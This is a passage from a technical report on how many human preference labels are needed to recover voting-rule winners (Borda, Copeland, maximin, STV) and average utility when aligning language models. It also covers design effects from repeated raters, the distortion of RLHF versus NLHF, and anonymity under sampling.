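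| Borda, maximin | (9/2ε²) · ln(2m/δ) | 2,700 |
| Copeland | (25/2ε²) · ln³(2m/δ) | 269,000 |
| Single transferable vote | (3m²/ε²) · (m ln 2 + ln(2m/δ)) | 388,000 |
| Any rule that depends only on the profile | (9(m!)²/2ε²) · ln(2m!/δ) | about 10¹⁷ |

None of the formulas include the size of the population, so a sample of 2,700 is as good for a country as for a town if the margin is the same share of the votes.

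The number of options matters very differently from rule to rule. For plurality it does not matter at all. First places add up to 100%, so only a few options can have large shares, and small shares have small sampling errors. (The standard error for an option with 1% of the first places is a fifth of that for an option with 50%.)

Copeland's rule needs more data because one changed ballot can move many majority contests at once. When the rule's margin is ε, the contests that matter may therefore be closer than ε by a factor of about log m, and the collector has to estimate them that much more accurately.

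Single transferable vote eliminates options over up to m − 1 rounds. A margin of ε guarantees only that any path to a wrong winner includes a round in which the eliminated option was really ahead of the last-placed one by about ε/m. The collector therefore needs accuracy of about ε/m for every set of options that might remain, and there are about 2^m such sets. This requirement may overstate the difficulty, since Bhattacharyya and Dey's only lower bound for this rule is of order (1/ε²) · ln(1/δ), the same as for plurality.

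The bound in the last row comes from estimating the share of the population that holds each of the m! possible rankings. It shows that a finite sample is always enough, but it is too large to be useful in practice with more than a handful of options.

### Why the Borda bound holds

The proof for Borda starts by scaling the points to lie between 0 and 1. With m options, position j then earns (m − j)/(m − 1), and an option's mean score is its average win rate.

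First, a margin of ε implies that the winner w leads every rival x by at least ε in average win rate (ignoring a difference of one vote). Rewriting a ballot that ranks w above x so that x is first and w is last reduces w's lead over x on that ballot by more than 1. If w's average lead were smaller than ε, rewriting fewer than a share ε of the ballots this way would erase it, which contradicts the margin. There are enough ballots to rewrite because those ranking w above x make up at least a share ε; otherwise, swapping w and x on all of them would put x level with w or ahead while changing too few ballots for the margin to allow it.

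Second, draw N random rankings and record the score of w minus the score of x on each. These differences lie between −1 and 1 and have a mean of at least ε. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it gives

P(x scores at least as high as w in the sample) ≤ e^(−Nε²/2).

There are m − 1 rivals, so the probability that any of them catches up is at most (m − 1) · e^(−Nε²/2). This is no more than δ if

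N ≥ (2/ε²) · ln((m − 1)/δ).

About 4,750 rankings are enough for 20 options, a margin of 5% and a 5% chance of failure. With 1,000 options the number rises only to about 7,900, but halving the margin quadruples it. Dey's constant is larger because the proof estimates each option's score separately, to within a third of the margin, instead of comparing the winner directly with each rival.

The second step also gives a guarantee that needs no margin. Any option whose average win rate is at least ε below the best option's is unlikely to overtake it in the sample. So with the same N, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the sampled Borda winner has an average win rate within ε of the highest. This guarantee may be enough for a developer who accepts the Borda score as the measure of quality.

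Preference datasets have far smaller samples. CoVal, for example, has about 17 voters and four responses per prompt. At that size, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the sample identifies the population's Borda winner with 95% probability only if that winner leads every rival by 69 percentage points in average win rate. The inequality is conservative because it allows for the most variable scores possible. A normal approximation for a population with widely varying rankings reduces the required lead to roughly 30 points, which is still very large.

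### Why fewer rankings will not do

For two options, the 1/ε² is roughly the number of flips needed to tell a coin with bias ε from a fair one. If a is ahead by 50% + ε to 50% − ε, its expected lead after N ballots is 2εN votes, while chance moves the lead by about √N votes. The expected lead exceeds this chance variation only when N is at least of order 1/ε². Every rule in the table reduces to majority voting when there are two options, so this lower bound applies to all of them.

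Bhattacharyya and Dey show that the factor ln m is also unavoidable for Borda and for every Condorcet-consistent rule. They construct m almost identical populations, one for each option. In option i's population, a share (1 + ε)/2 of the voters rank i in the top half, and everything else is random. Option i wins there by a margin proportional to ε, so a collector who can name the winner can identify the population. One random ranking provides at most about ε² units of information about which population it came from. Identifying one of m populations takes about ln m units, so the collector needs on the order of (ln m)/ε² rankings.

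### When nobody knows the margin

A collector can use the formulas to decide how many rankings to gather only if the margin is known, which it usually isn't before the survey. Sampling until one option looks clearly ahead is unsafe, because each extra look at the data is another chance to stop with the wrong winner.

De, Kar and Sanyal (2026), in *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections*, describe a remedy for plurality. The collector estimates all vote shares to within γ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, dividing the total allowance for error among the rounds. The collector stops when the gap between the two leading estimates is large compared with γ. If the required gap is more than 2γ, the leader must really be ahead whenever all estimates are within γ of the true shares. With estimates that accurate, the collector in the running example, where a leads b by 10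 points in first places, stops by γ = 1/64. Not knowing the margin in advance increases the number of samples needed by only logarithmic factors.

Another approach is to estimate the margin itself. Dey shows that (12/ε²) · ln(2/δ) random ballots determine a plurality election's margin to within ε. An accuracy of 10 percentage points with 99% confidence takes about 6,400 ballots. (Dey's own worked example gives 3,600, which is what the formula yields for 90% confidence.)

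De and colleagues mainly study elections in which each district chooses a plurality winner and the option that wins the most districts wins overall. A comparison of language models has the same form if it counts the prompts on which each model gets the most votes. Here, too, ε is the share of all votes that would have to change. The obvious method samples about 1/ε² districts and polls about 1/ε² voters in each, or about 1/ε⁴ voters in total. Their method needs only about 1/ε² voters in total, up to logarithmic factors, even if the districts differ greatly in size.

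### One random pair per rater

Most raters label one pair instead of giving a complete ranking. Labeling one pair is the t = 2 case of the design Bentert and Skowron study, which uses random sets of t options. To estimate an option's Borda score, the collector divides the option's wins by the number of comparisons it appeared in.

This estimate is unbiased (right on average), because a random rater compares the option with a random rival. Random pairs lead to the right winner if every option's estimated average is within half of the winner's lead. Write Δ for that lead in average win rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, (2/Δ²) · ln(2m/δ) labels per option are enough, if each option meets all its rivals equally often. Each label counts towards two options, so the total is

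N = (m/Δ²) · ln(2m/δ).

Unlike the formula for complete rankings, this one includes the factor m. With 20 options, a lead of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, it gives about 53,500 labels, against 4,750 complete rankings. But ranking 20 options by comparing two at a time takes a person at least 61 comparisons on average, so the complete rankings would require about 290,000 judgements. Random pairs therefore need fewer judgements to find a Borda winner. These calculations assume one label per rater, because several labels from the same person are correlated and carry less information than the same number from different people.

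Bentert and Skowron state their own error bound in relative terms. Let S be an option's score summed over all voters, and let α₁ be the points for coming first in a set of t. The probability that the estimate is wrong by a factor of more than 1 ± ε is then at most

2 · exp(−ε² · t · S / (6 · m · α₁)).

Bentert and Skowron illustrate their bound with 21 candidates and t = 2. They write that estimating the winner's score to within 1% with probability 0.999 takes about 72,000 voters. This figure appears in both the 2019 full version and the 2020 AAAI version, but it doesn't follow from their bound. In the theorem, a first place is worth one point, so a winner with an average win rate of 50% has S = n/2 for n voters. Setting the bound equal to 0.001 then gives about 9.6 million voters. The figure of 72,000 comes from using the ordinary Borda score, which is 20 times as large, and leaving out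 the factors 2 and 6. The same substitution reproduces their other example, a failure probability of about 4/10⁴² for a million voters.

The bound is conservative, and a normal approximation is more accurate. An error of 1% on a win rate of 50% is half a percentage point. Estimating an option's win rate that closely with probability 0.999 takes about 108,000 comparisons involving that option. Only 2 in 21 voters compare any given option, so the survey needs about 1.1 million voters. With 72,000 voters, the estimate would be within 1% only about 59% of the time. The mistake affects the illustration and not the theorem, but anyone who used the 72,000 figure to plan a survey would recruit about a fifteenth of the voters required.

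### Why maximin is more expensive

Maximin judges an option by its worst contest, so the collector has to know the win rate on individual pairs. Comparisons with other rivals don't help. When each rater ranks t of the m options, a given option appears in a random set with probability t/m, but a given pair appears together with probability

t(t − 1) / (m(m − 1)),

or roughly (t/m)². Bentert and Skowron's bound for maximin accordingly has t²/m² in the exponent where the Borda bound has t/m. The number of raters must grow by a factor of order (m/t)² compared with complete rankings.

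With 50 options and one random pair per rater, each pair receives an average of one label per 1,225 raters, so averaging 100 labels per pair takes 122,500 raters. If each rater ranks ten options, about 2,700 raters are enough. For Borda, an average of 100 comparisons per option takes only 2,500 raters, even if each rater compares one pair.

The maximin estimate is also biased, unlike the Borda estimate. Suppose option A ties with each of its 49 rivals, so its true maximin score is 50%. With 100 labels per pair, each observed win rate has a standard error of 5 points, and the lowest of the 49 averages about 39%. Suppose option B loses to one rival by 45 to 55, ties with A and beats all the others by 80 to 20. Its true score is 45%, but its sampled score averages about 44% because only two of its contests are close. At this sample size, the rule therefore tends to choose B over A, even though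 A has the higher true score. The bias disappears as labels accumulate on each pair.

Bentert and Skowron also ran simulations with 50 candidates, in which voters either ranked a random set of candidates or listed their few favourites. Random sets gave better results for most ways of generating preferences, except when the preferences had very little structure. A few hundred voters were usually enough for a reasonably good outcome, fewer than the large numbers above because the criterion is easier to meet. They measured the true score of the chosen candidate as a fraction of the best candidate's score. Choosing a candidate with an average win rate of 68% when the best has 70% therefore counts as 97% success, although it is the wrong winner.

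The same kind of approximation can help with scoring rules that sets of t options cannot recover exactly. Bentert and Skowron consider a rule that gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third, and so on. With 50 options, sets of five are enough to compute a substitute rule whose points differ from these by at most 0.15. This maximum difference falls to 0.03 with sets of ten and to 0.0003 with sets of twenty. Adding voters makes the estimate of the substitute rule more precise but does not reduce the difference between the two rules.

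### Counting wins or fitting a model

Statisticians have studied the same problem as one of ranking items from noisy comparisons. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse the simplest method, which ranks options by the number of comparisons they win. They call it Copeland counting, but it estimates each option's average win rate, so in this report's terms it is Borda.

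They let the number of comparisons per pair be random and make no assumption about the win rates. If the best option leads the second by Δ, counting wins finds it from about 32 · m ln m / Δ² labels, with an error probability of at most 1/m¹⁴. They also prove that with fewer than about m ln m / (98Δ²) labels, every method has some population on which it fails at least one time in seven. The two numbers differ by a factor of about 3,100, partly because the first is for near certainty. Both grow as m ln m / Δ², which matches the Hoeffding calculation for random pairs. For pairwise labels, *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the error. It also extends the analysis to raters who rank larger sets.

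Earlier bounds relied on stronger assumptions. Rajkumar and Agarwal's *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014) works out how many comparisons several ranking methods need under conditions such as a Bradley–Terry model. Shah and Wainwright found those bounds loose by at least an order of magnitude where the two analyses overlap.

Their lower bound holds even if the win rates follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly and the collector knows this, so in the worst case, fitting the model instead of counting wins reduces the number of labels by at most a constant factor. When the model is true, fitting it comes close to the best possible rate. *Rank Centrality* (2012) proves this for a method that scores options using a random walk between them, and cites a later proof by Hajek and colleagues for maximum likelihood, the method that RLHF uses.

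Counting and fitting differ more when the model is false, as it usually is for a divided population. In Shah and Wainwright's experiments, a method designed for Bradley–Terry data performed poorly on other kinds of data, and *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* also finds an advantage for counting when the model is false. Fitting has an advantage if the model is true but some options face stronger opponents than others, because it corrects for the strength of the opponents and a simple count of wins does not.

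All of these rates grow with the number of options, so they would be impractical for the virtually unlimited set of responses that a language model can write. Reward models avoid this by describing responses with a limited number of features, so the number of labels needed depends on the number of features instead. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies rewards that are weighted sums of d features. The best achievable error in the weights is of order d/n for n labels. If only k of the features matter, it falls to order (k/n) · ln(d/k), even when nobody knows in advance which ones matter. With 4,096 features of which 40 matter, the error is about 22 times smaller, ignoring constants. But this theory assumes that a single reward function lies behind all the labels. It tells us how many labels are needed to learn that function and does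 not address which option should win when raters want different things.

### The running example

In the running example, the Borda winner b leads a by Δ = 0.175 in average win rate. Suppose each rater gives one label and all three pairs receive the same number of labels. With m = 3 and δ = 0.05, the formula for random pairs gives about 470 labels.

The Condorcet winner is a, which beats both b and c by 55 to 45. The sample identifies a if a also wins both contests in the sample. With k labels on each pair, the chance that a fails to win a given contest is at most e^(−2k · 0.05²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Allowing a 2.5% chance of failure in each contest gives k = 738, or about 2,200 labels over the three pairs. A collector who knew in advance that the comparison of b with c was irrelevant could collect only about 1,500.

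Both numbers are larger than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case. Normal approximations give about 90 labels to identify the Borda winner and about 1,100 to identify the Condorcet winner. A dataset of 500 labels would almost certainly show b as the Borda winner but leave real doubt about whether a majority prefers a to b.

Borda winners are not easier to find in general, because the number of labels needed can depend more on how close the election is under each rule than on the rule itself. If the group that ranks a > b > c grows from 55% to 66% of the population, a wins its contests by 66 to 34, and about 220 labels are enough to identify it as the Condorcet winner. But b's lead in average win rate shrinks to 0.01 (0.67 against 0.66), which raises the number of labels required by the Borda formula to about 144,000.

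### From winners to axioms

Once a sample reliably recovers a rule's winner, some of the rule's axioms carry over to the sampled version. Many axioms constrain the outcomes of a fixed number of elections. Condorcet consistency and unanimity each concern one election, anonymity concerns two (the original and one in which voters have exchanged ballots), and reinforcement concerns three (one for each of two groups and one for the groups combined).

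Suppose a rule satisfies an axiom about k profiles, and for each profile the sample gives the wrong winner with probability at most δ. The probability that at least one of the k winners is wrong is then at most kδ. If none is wrong, the sampled winners are the true winners, which satisfy the axiom. **The sampled rule therefore satisfies the axiom on those profiles with probability at least 1 − kδ.** The k samples need not be independent, so the same ballots can be used for more than one profile. The argument applies to single winners, and choosing a committee of several options needs separate bounds.

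For example, Borda satisfies reinforcement. If each of the three elections has a 5% chance of failure, the sampled version satisfies it too with probability at least 85%. Raising that to 95% requires reducing each chance of failure, δ, to 1.67%. With four options and complete rankings, this takes only about 27% more ballots per election, because the bound depends on δ logarithmically. Copeland's rule violates reinforcement, so its sampled version can violate it even when every election recovers the correct winner.

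The guarantee covers k particular profiles, not all profiles at once. This matters for a dataset with many prompts. If each of CoVal's 986 prompts had a 5% chance of a wrong winner, we should expect about 49 wrong winners. To be 95% sure of having none, a collector would have to reduce the chance of a wrong winner on each prompt to about 1 in 20,000.

Every profile that the axiom mentions also needs a clear margin. For some axioms, this excludes most of the cases that the axiom could rule out. *Monotonicity*, for instance, requires that an option not lose because a voter ranks it higher, and single transferable vote violates this in some elections. But a guarantee that assumes a margin covers only elections in which no single ballot can change the winner, and in those elections every rule passes this single-voter test.

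The argument gives no guarantee near a tie. Suppose 50.1% of the population prefers a to b, and a easily beats everything else, so a is the Condorcet winner. In a sample of 1,000 labels comparing a and b, a leads only about 52% of the time, so a Condorcet-consistent rule applied to the labels will miss the winner in nearly half of all samples.

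## Is it better to ask more people or to ask each person more?

The sample sizes for pairwise labels so far assume that every label comes from a different person, which is rarely true. HH's 115 raters gave about 1,470 labels each. Even on Arena, where anyone can vote, an early dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, according to Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*

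Labels from new people usually add more precision than extra labels from the same rater. But learning how one person's answers are related requires several labels from that person, no matter how many other people are asked.

### What another label from the same rater is worth

Suppose n raters give d labels each. Score a label 1 if it favours option x and 0 otherwise. Let v be the variance of one label, and r the correlation between two labels from the same rater. The sum of one rater's labels then has variance dv + d(d − 1)rv, because each of the d(d − 1) ordered pairs of labels contributes a covariance of rv. Adding up the n raters and dividing by the square of nd gives the variance of the overall average:

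(v / nd) · (1 + (d − 1)r).

Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (d − 1)r the *design effect*. The nd labels are equivalent to only nd / (1 + (d − 1)r) independent labels, and this number never exceeds n/r, however large d is.

If 3,000 people give one label each, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If 150 people give 20 labels each and the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the 3,000 labels are worth 625 independent ones and the standard error is 2 points. However many labels those 150 people gave, the total would never be worth more than 750 independent labels. In HH, a correlation of only 0.05 would make 169,352 labels worth about 2,270 independent ones for a question that all of them bear on, such as how often people prefer the longer response.

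Saravanan and colleagues show that, when both labels concern the same pair, two different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. The gap is exactly τ/2, where τ is the variance between people in their average answer. Dividing the gap by the rate at which different people disagree gives r. If two people disagree on a pair 48% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 12% of the time, then r is 0.75. In the running example, where 55% always prefer a to b and 45% always prefer b, r is 1, so asking anyone twice adds no information.

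One person's labels on different pairs can be almost as redundant. In the running example, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers a to c, so once someone has chosen a over b, asking them about a and c adds nothing. Identifying b as the Borda winner takes about 90 people if each labels one pair, and about 50 people, or 150 labels, if each labels all three. Correlation between a person's answers can also help when estimating a difference. To find out whether a or b does better against c, it may be best to ask the same people to compare each with c, because their general opinion of c then cancels out.

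### Distortion

Precise win rates may still point to an option that gives people little benefit on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much a voting rule can lose in this way. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option, and prefers x to y with probability

σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))),

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve from earlier. Utilities differ from person to person, but everyone has the same β. They call β the temperature, although answers become *more* predictable as it rises. At β = 0 people answer at random, and at β = 4.6 a person picks their worst option over their best 1% of the time.

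The *distortion* of a rule is the largest possible ratio, across all populations, of the best option's average utility to the average utility of what the rule selects, assuming unlimited raters. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF, which amounts to the Borda rule here, with *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF). NLHF dispenses with the reward model and looks for a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in pairwise comparisons. If the trained model may drift freely from its starting point, that distribution is a maximal lottery. Its distortion is exactly

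D = (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.34 at β = 4.6 and close to β/2 for large β.

D is the ratio of two slopes, β/4 to σ(β) − ½. The curve is steepest where a person is nearly indifferent, so a slight preference moves the win rate by up to β/4 per unit of utility, while the strongest possible preference moves it by only σ(β) − ½. The win rate of x against y, minus ½, is therefore at most (β/4) times the average utility of x minus (σ(β) − ½) times the average utility of y. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best option, so taking x to be the lottery and y to be the best option shows that the best option's average utility is at most D times the lottery's.

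The proof for Borda uses the inequality twice and gives an upper bound of D² on its distortion, or 5.5 at β = 4.6. For some ways of choosing the pairs, Borda's distortion is at least 3.1. When training must keep the model close to its starting point, NLHF's distortion is still at most D, but RLHF's can grow exponentially in β.

### When extra labels stop helping

These figures assume unlimited raters. With n raters and d labels each, the average utility can fall short of the guaranteed share by an error of the following order:

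| Rule | Error in average utility |
|---|---|
| Borda | (1/β²) · √( log(mnβ) / (n · min(1, d·μ_min²)) ) + m · log(mnβ) / (n·β²·μ_min²) |
| NLHF | (1/β) · √( log(mn) / (n · min(1, d·μ_min²)) ) + log(mn) / (n·β·μ_min²) |

The collector draws both options of each pair at random, and μ_min is the probability of drawing the least likely option. The number of labels per rater, d, appears only in the factor min(1, d·μ_min²). Once d reaches 1/μ_min², this factor stays at 1 and only adding raters reduces the error. With m equally likely options, this happens at m² labels per rater, which is 16 for four options and 400 for twenty. The last term in each row does not depend on d.

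The factor comes from a design effect. Let q be the probability that a random label concerns a particular pair, and assume, as Gölz and colleagues do for this calculation, that a person who sees the same pair again repeats their answer. The variance of the pair's estimated win rate then contains the factor 1 − q + dq = 1 + (d − 1)q, which is the design effect with q in place of r. If raters hardly ever see a pair twice, more labels from the same people are nearly as good as labels from new people for estimating that pair's win rate. Never showing a rater the same pair twice improves the bounds.

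The limit of m² is too high for Borda, because Borda averages an option's win rates over many pairs, and a rater who loves or hates an option answers all of its comparisons the same way. The table shows how many independent labels 20,000 labels on 20 options are equivalent to when they are divided among different numbers of raters.

| Raters × labels each | For the win rate on one pair | For the average win rate of an option that people love or hate |
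|---|---|---|
| 20,000 × 1 | 100 | 1,900 |
| 1,000 × 20 | 91 | 677 |
| 100 × 200 | 50 | 95 |

Collecting 20 labels per person instead of one reduces the information about a pair by 9% and the information about a polarising option by 64%.

### A small group that cares a lot

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person gives one label and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below D. In their construction at β = 4.6, a minority of 18.7% has utility 1 for option a and 0 for everything else, while the other 81.3% have utility 0 for a and 0.1 for everything else. The minority prefers a in 99% of comparisons and the majority in 39%, so a wins exactly 50% of the time against every rival. Comparisons between the other options also split evenly.

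Each label is therefore equally likely to favor either option, whichever option is a. A rule can only guess which one is a, and with many options it will almost always guess wrong, even though a has an average utility of 0.187 and the others have 0.081. The minority's strong preference has the same effect on the labels as a little more noise in the majority's answers.

If each person gives two or more labels, this argument no longer covers every rule, because a rule could use the links between one person's answers. Gölz and colleagues extend the bound to rules that give a *Condorcet loser*, an option that loses to every other option by majority, a probability of at most 1/m. Borda and maximal lotteries both qualify. The proof makes the majority like the other options very slightly more, so that *a* narrowly loses every contest. Such a rule must then choose *a* with probability at most 1/m,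 even if the data show that *a* has the highest average utility. More information would not help these rules, because the majority results would still limit how often they can choose *a*.

### What linked labels reveal

Suppose each person in this population compares a with two different rivals, and their two answers are independent given their utilities. Then a wins both comparisons for 31% of people, while any other option would win both for 25%. The difference comes from the minority, who nearly always choose a, and a sample of several hundred people would be enough to detect it.

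With two labels per person, we can tell that a is unusual but not whether it is unusually good. In the mirror-image population, 18.7% of people have utility 0 for a and 1 for everything else, while the rest have 0.1 for a and 0 for everything else. All win rates are again 50%, and a again wins both comparisons for 31% of people, but now it is the worst option. A rule that chooses a with probability 1/2 gets a distortion of 1.4 in both populations, which is better than 2.3 but still above 1. With three labels per person, we can tell the two populations apart, because a wins all three comparisons for 23% of people in the original and 19% in the mirror image.

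Aiyer and Shao's general result is that ranking options by average utility, when the averages differ by at least Δ, takes on the order of log(1/Δ) labels from each person on the same pair. With fewer labels, two populations with opposite rankings can produce identical data. The obvious method, which estimates each person's utilities and then averages them, needs on the order of 1/Δ² labels per person because its individual estimates are biased.

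One of their better methods starts from a series. If a person prefers x to y with probability p, the utility difference is log(p/(1 − p)) divided by β, and

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, summing over k = 1, 2, 3, ...

Here p^k is the probability that the person's first k answers all favour x. So if a person's first s answers are the same and the next one differs, a score of (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/s)/β, made negative if those s answers favour y, is right on average. Aiyer and Shao also stop asking at random and give later answers more weight to compensate, so that the average number of questions per person does not grow as Δ shrinks. In their simulations, this average stayed between 1 and 2.24.

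The number of repetitions needed depends heavily on β. To keep the bias in the average utility difference to at most 0.01, the bound requires up to 12 repetitions when β is 1 and about 270 when β is 4.6. More are needed at higher β because people answer more predictably, so they rarely give the contradictory answers that reveal how strongly they feel. The theory assumes that repeated answers are independent, but someone who sees the same question again may remember what they said.

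Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, avoid asking anyone the same question twice. They first prove that anonymous labels cannot reveal the ranking by average reward under any continuous model of how people choose. They then use two labels from each person, on different items, to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The correction approximates the win rate by

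σ(Δ̄) + ½ · σ''(Δ̄) · V,

where Δ̄ is the average reward difference between two responses, V is its variance across people, and σ'' is the second derivative of σ. Standard DPO leaves out the term with V. To estimate V, they train a model to predict how likely one person is to give a particular answer to each of two questions, and then apply it to the same question twice. The correction cannot tell the mirror-image populations apart, because it treats both sides of an even split alike. In a simulation with three types of people, though, it moved the trained policy away from a compromise that standard DPO favoured and towards the responses with the highest average reward.

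### When every type labels every item

Shirali and colleagues also consider much richer data, in which people belong to a few equally common types and one person of each type labels every item. A simple method then recovers the average reward: keep only the items on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous verdict favours x over y are

∏ σ(Δ_u) / σ(−Δ_u) = e^(Σ Δ_u),

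where Δ_u is type u's reward for x minus its reward for y. The logarithm of the odds is therefore the number of types times the average difference.

Suppose one type prefers x by 3 and two types prefer y by 1 each. Then x wins 49.7% of comparisons, so y wins by majority even though x has the higher average reward. Raters of all three types agree on x 6.9% of the time and on y 2.5% of the time. x wins 73% of these unanimous items, which correctly identifies it as better on average, but the 91% of items on which the raters disagree are discarded.

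Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training objective in a broad class that is statistically consistent for the best policy must ignore every item with any disagreement. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and an objective that trains the policy directly and depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the new and original models assign to them. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids this limitation but requires more computation and storage.

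They tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, on HH data relabelled by three types of simulated rater, which preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But they redrew the labels on each item until all three types agreed, so the comparison leaves out the method's main drawback, the number of labels needed to reach agreement. In the example above, that would be about 32 per item.

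### Can other information replace the links?

Single labels are enough if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proves that the majority on every pair then prefers the option with the higher average utility. The paper fits a reward model that agrees with as many labels as possible, instead of one that matches the win rates. With simulated raters modelled on real people, and without imposing symmetry, this reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. The population with the devoted minority breaks the symmetry condition, since a few people like option a very much and many dislike it slightly. Single labels can't reveal this, because a population in which nobody cares would produce the same even splits.

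Knowing which groups raters belong to can also help. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) collect one label per person, record the person's groups, and serve different responses to different groups. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the bound D still applies. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. The method suits a product that can treat users differently, but it does not produce a single outcome for everyone.

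All of these methods for recovering average utility infer how much people care from their choices. If a method assumes the same β for everyone, a person who clicks carelessly looks like a person with weak preferences, so the careless person counts for less. A developer who doesn't accept this way of comparing people, or who wants the majority's choice anyway, has less reason to pay for linked labels.

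### Recruitment, fatigue and identifiers

If labels were the only expense, one label per person would usually give the most precise win rates. But raters also have to be found, screened and trained. If recruiting a person costs as much as C labels, the number of labels per person that gives the smallest variance for a given budget is

d = √( C · (1 − r) / r ).

With C = 20 and r = 0.2, the best number of labels per person is about nine. Including the cost of recruitment reverses the earlier comparison. The 150 people who give 20 labels each now cost as much as 6,000 labels, and the same money would buy only 285 people who give one label each. The 150 people's labels are equivalent to 625 independent labels, compared with 285 for the larger group. The best option is about 207 people with nine labels each, which is equivalent to 716 independent labels.

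Fatigue lowers the best number of comparisons to ask of each rater. If a rater reverses a share e of their answers by mistake, a label on a close contest carries (1 − 2e)² as much information as an accurate one. If the rater's error rate climbs from 5% to 20% during a long session, the information in each such label falls from 81% to 36% of an accurate label's, while the pay per label stays the same.

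A dataset keeps the information in linked labels only if it records which labels came from the same person. A random code for each rater is enough. The released HH data has no such codes, so nobody can estimate r from it. If r were 0.05, a standard error that treats HH's labels as independent would be too small by a factor of more than eight. For developers who mostly want single labels, Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated answers on a small subset, which is enough to estimate how much of the disagreement is lasting.

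## Does every rater and every option still count equally?

Rater codes also show how much of a dataset each person contributed, and the shares can be very unequal. Voting theory calls equal treatment of voters anonymity and equal treatment of options neutrality. The usual formulas for turning labels into a winner satisfy both, but the way the collector gathers the labels can still make the treatment unequal.

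### Anonymity before and after sampling

Borda, Copeland's rule and the Bradley–Terry fit all start from how many labels favor each option in each pair. They don't use who gave which label, so the result stays the same if two raters swap their finished answers. Almost every preference dataset is anonymous in this sense.

Exchanging two raters' *preferences*, however, can change the winner, because each rater keeps the same questions. Suppose one rater ranks a > b > c and compares b with c, while another ranks b > c > a and compares a with b. Both labels favour b, so b wins. If the two raters exchange preferences, b still beats c, but a now beats b, so a wins. The preferences of people whom the collector never asks cannot affect the outcome at all.

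Sampling can still preserve *anonymity in distribution*, which means that if people exchange preferences, the probability of every outcome before the sample is drawn stays the same. This holds if the collector puts all N people in a queue, with every order equally likely, and questions them in turn, stopping at any point. The questions can depend on a person's place in the queue and on earlier answers, but on nothing else about the person. Any rule can then turn the answers, without names, into an outcome.

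1. Write p₁, ..., p_N for the people's preferences (including how often each makes mistakes) and τ(k) for the person in place k. Apart from chance events such as mistakes and tie-breaks, the outcome depends only on the sequence p_τ(1), p_τ(2), ...
2. Let people exchange preferences, so that person i now holds p_π(i), where π is any rearrangement of the N people. The sequence becomes p_π(τ(1)), p_π(τ(2)), ...
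3. Rearranging a uniformly random order gives another uniformly random order. The two sequences have the same distribution, so the outcomes do too.

### One rater as a random dictator

The proof covers every rule and any number of labels, so it guarantees little. Suppose the collector in the running example asks only the first person in the queue, who labels all three pairs. Any rule that respects unanimity returns that person's favourite, which is a with probability 55% and b with probability 45%. Voting theorists call this procedure *random dictatorship*, in which everyone has the same chance of being chosen but the person chosen has all the influence.

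The dictator's labels are still right on average. Someone who ranks a > b > c gives the three options Borda averages of 1, 0.5 and 0, and someone who ranks b > c > a gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Weighting these by 55% and 45% gives expected scores of 0.55, 0.725 and 0.225, which are exactly the population's scores. Option b has the highest expected score, but a wins more often because the winner depends only on which option scores higher, not by how much. The 55% of raters who prefer a put it 0.5 ahead of b, while the other 45% put b ahead of a by 1.

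If several random people each label all three pairs, b wins the Borda count when fewer than two-thirds of them rank a first, and ties with a when exactly two-thirds do. The probability that b wins rises from 45% with one rater to 73% with ten and 99% with 100.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that each comparison usually has at most one labeler, so single-rater elections are common in practice. In HH, the single rater for each prompt is the only voter, and therefore a dictator, until the reward model pools prompts.

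### When influence belongs to the person

Anonymity in distribution can hold even when workloads are unequal. If the first person in the queue gives 1,000 labels and everyone else gives one, each person still has the same chance of being first. The guarantee fails when the heavier workload is tied to a particular person, such as a crowdworker who returns every day or an Arena user who votes far more than others. A few votes can matter in a close contest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing a small fraction of a leaderboard's votes can change which models lead.

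Letting raters choose their tasks also breaks the guarantee. If 55% of the population prefers a to b, but people who prefer b are twice as likely to answer the question about the pair, then a's observed win rate converges to 0.55 / (0.55 + 2 × 0.45), or about 38%.

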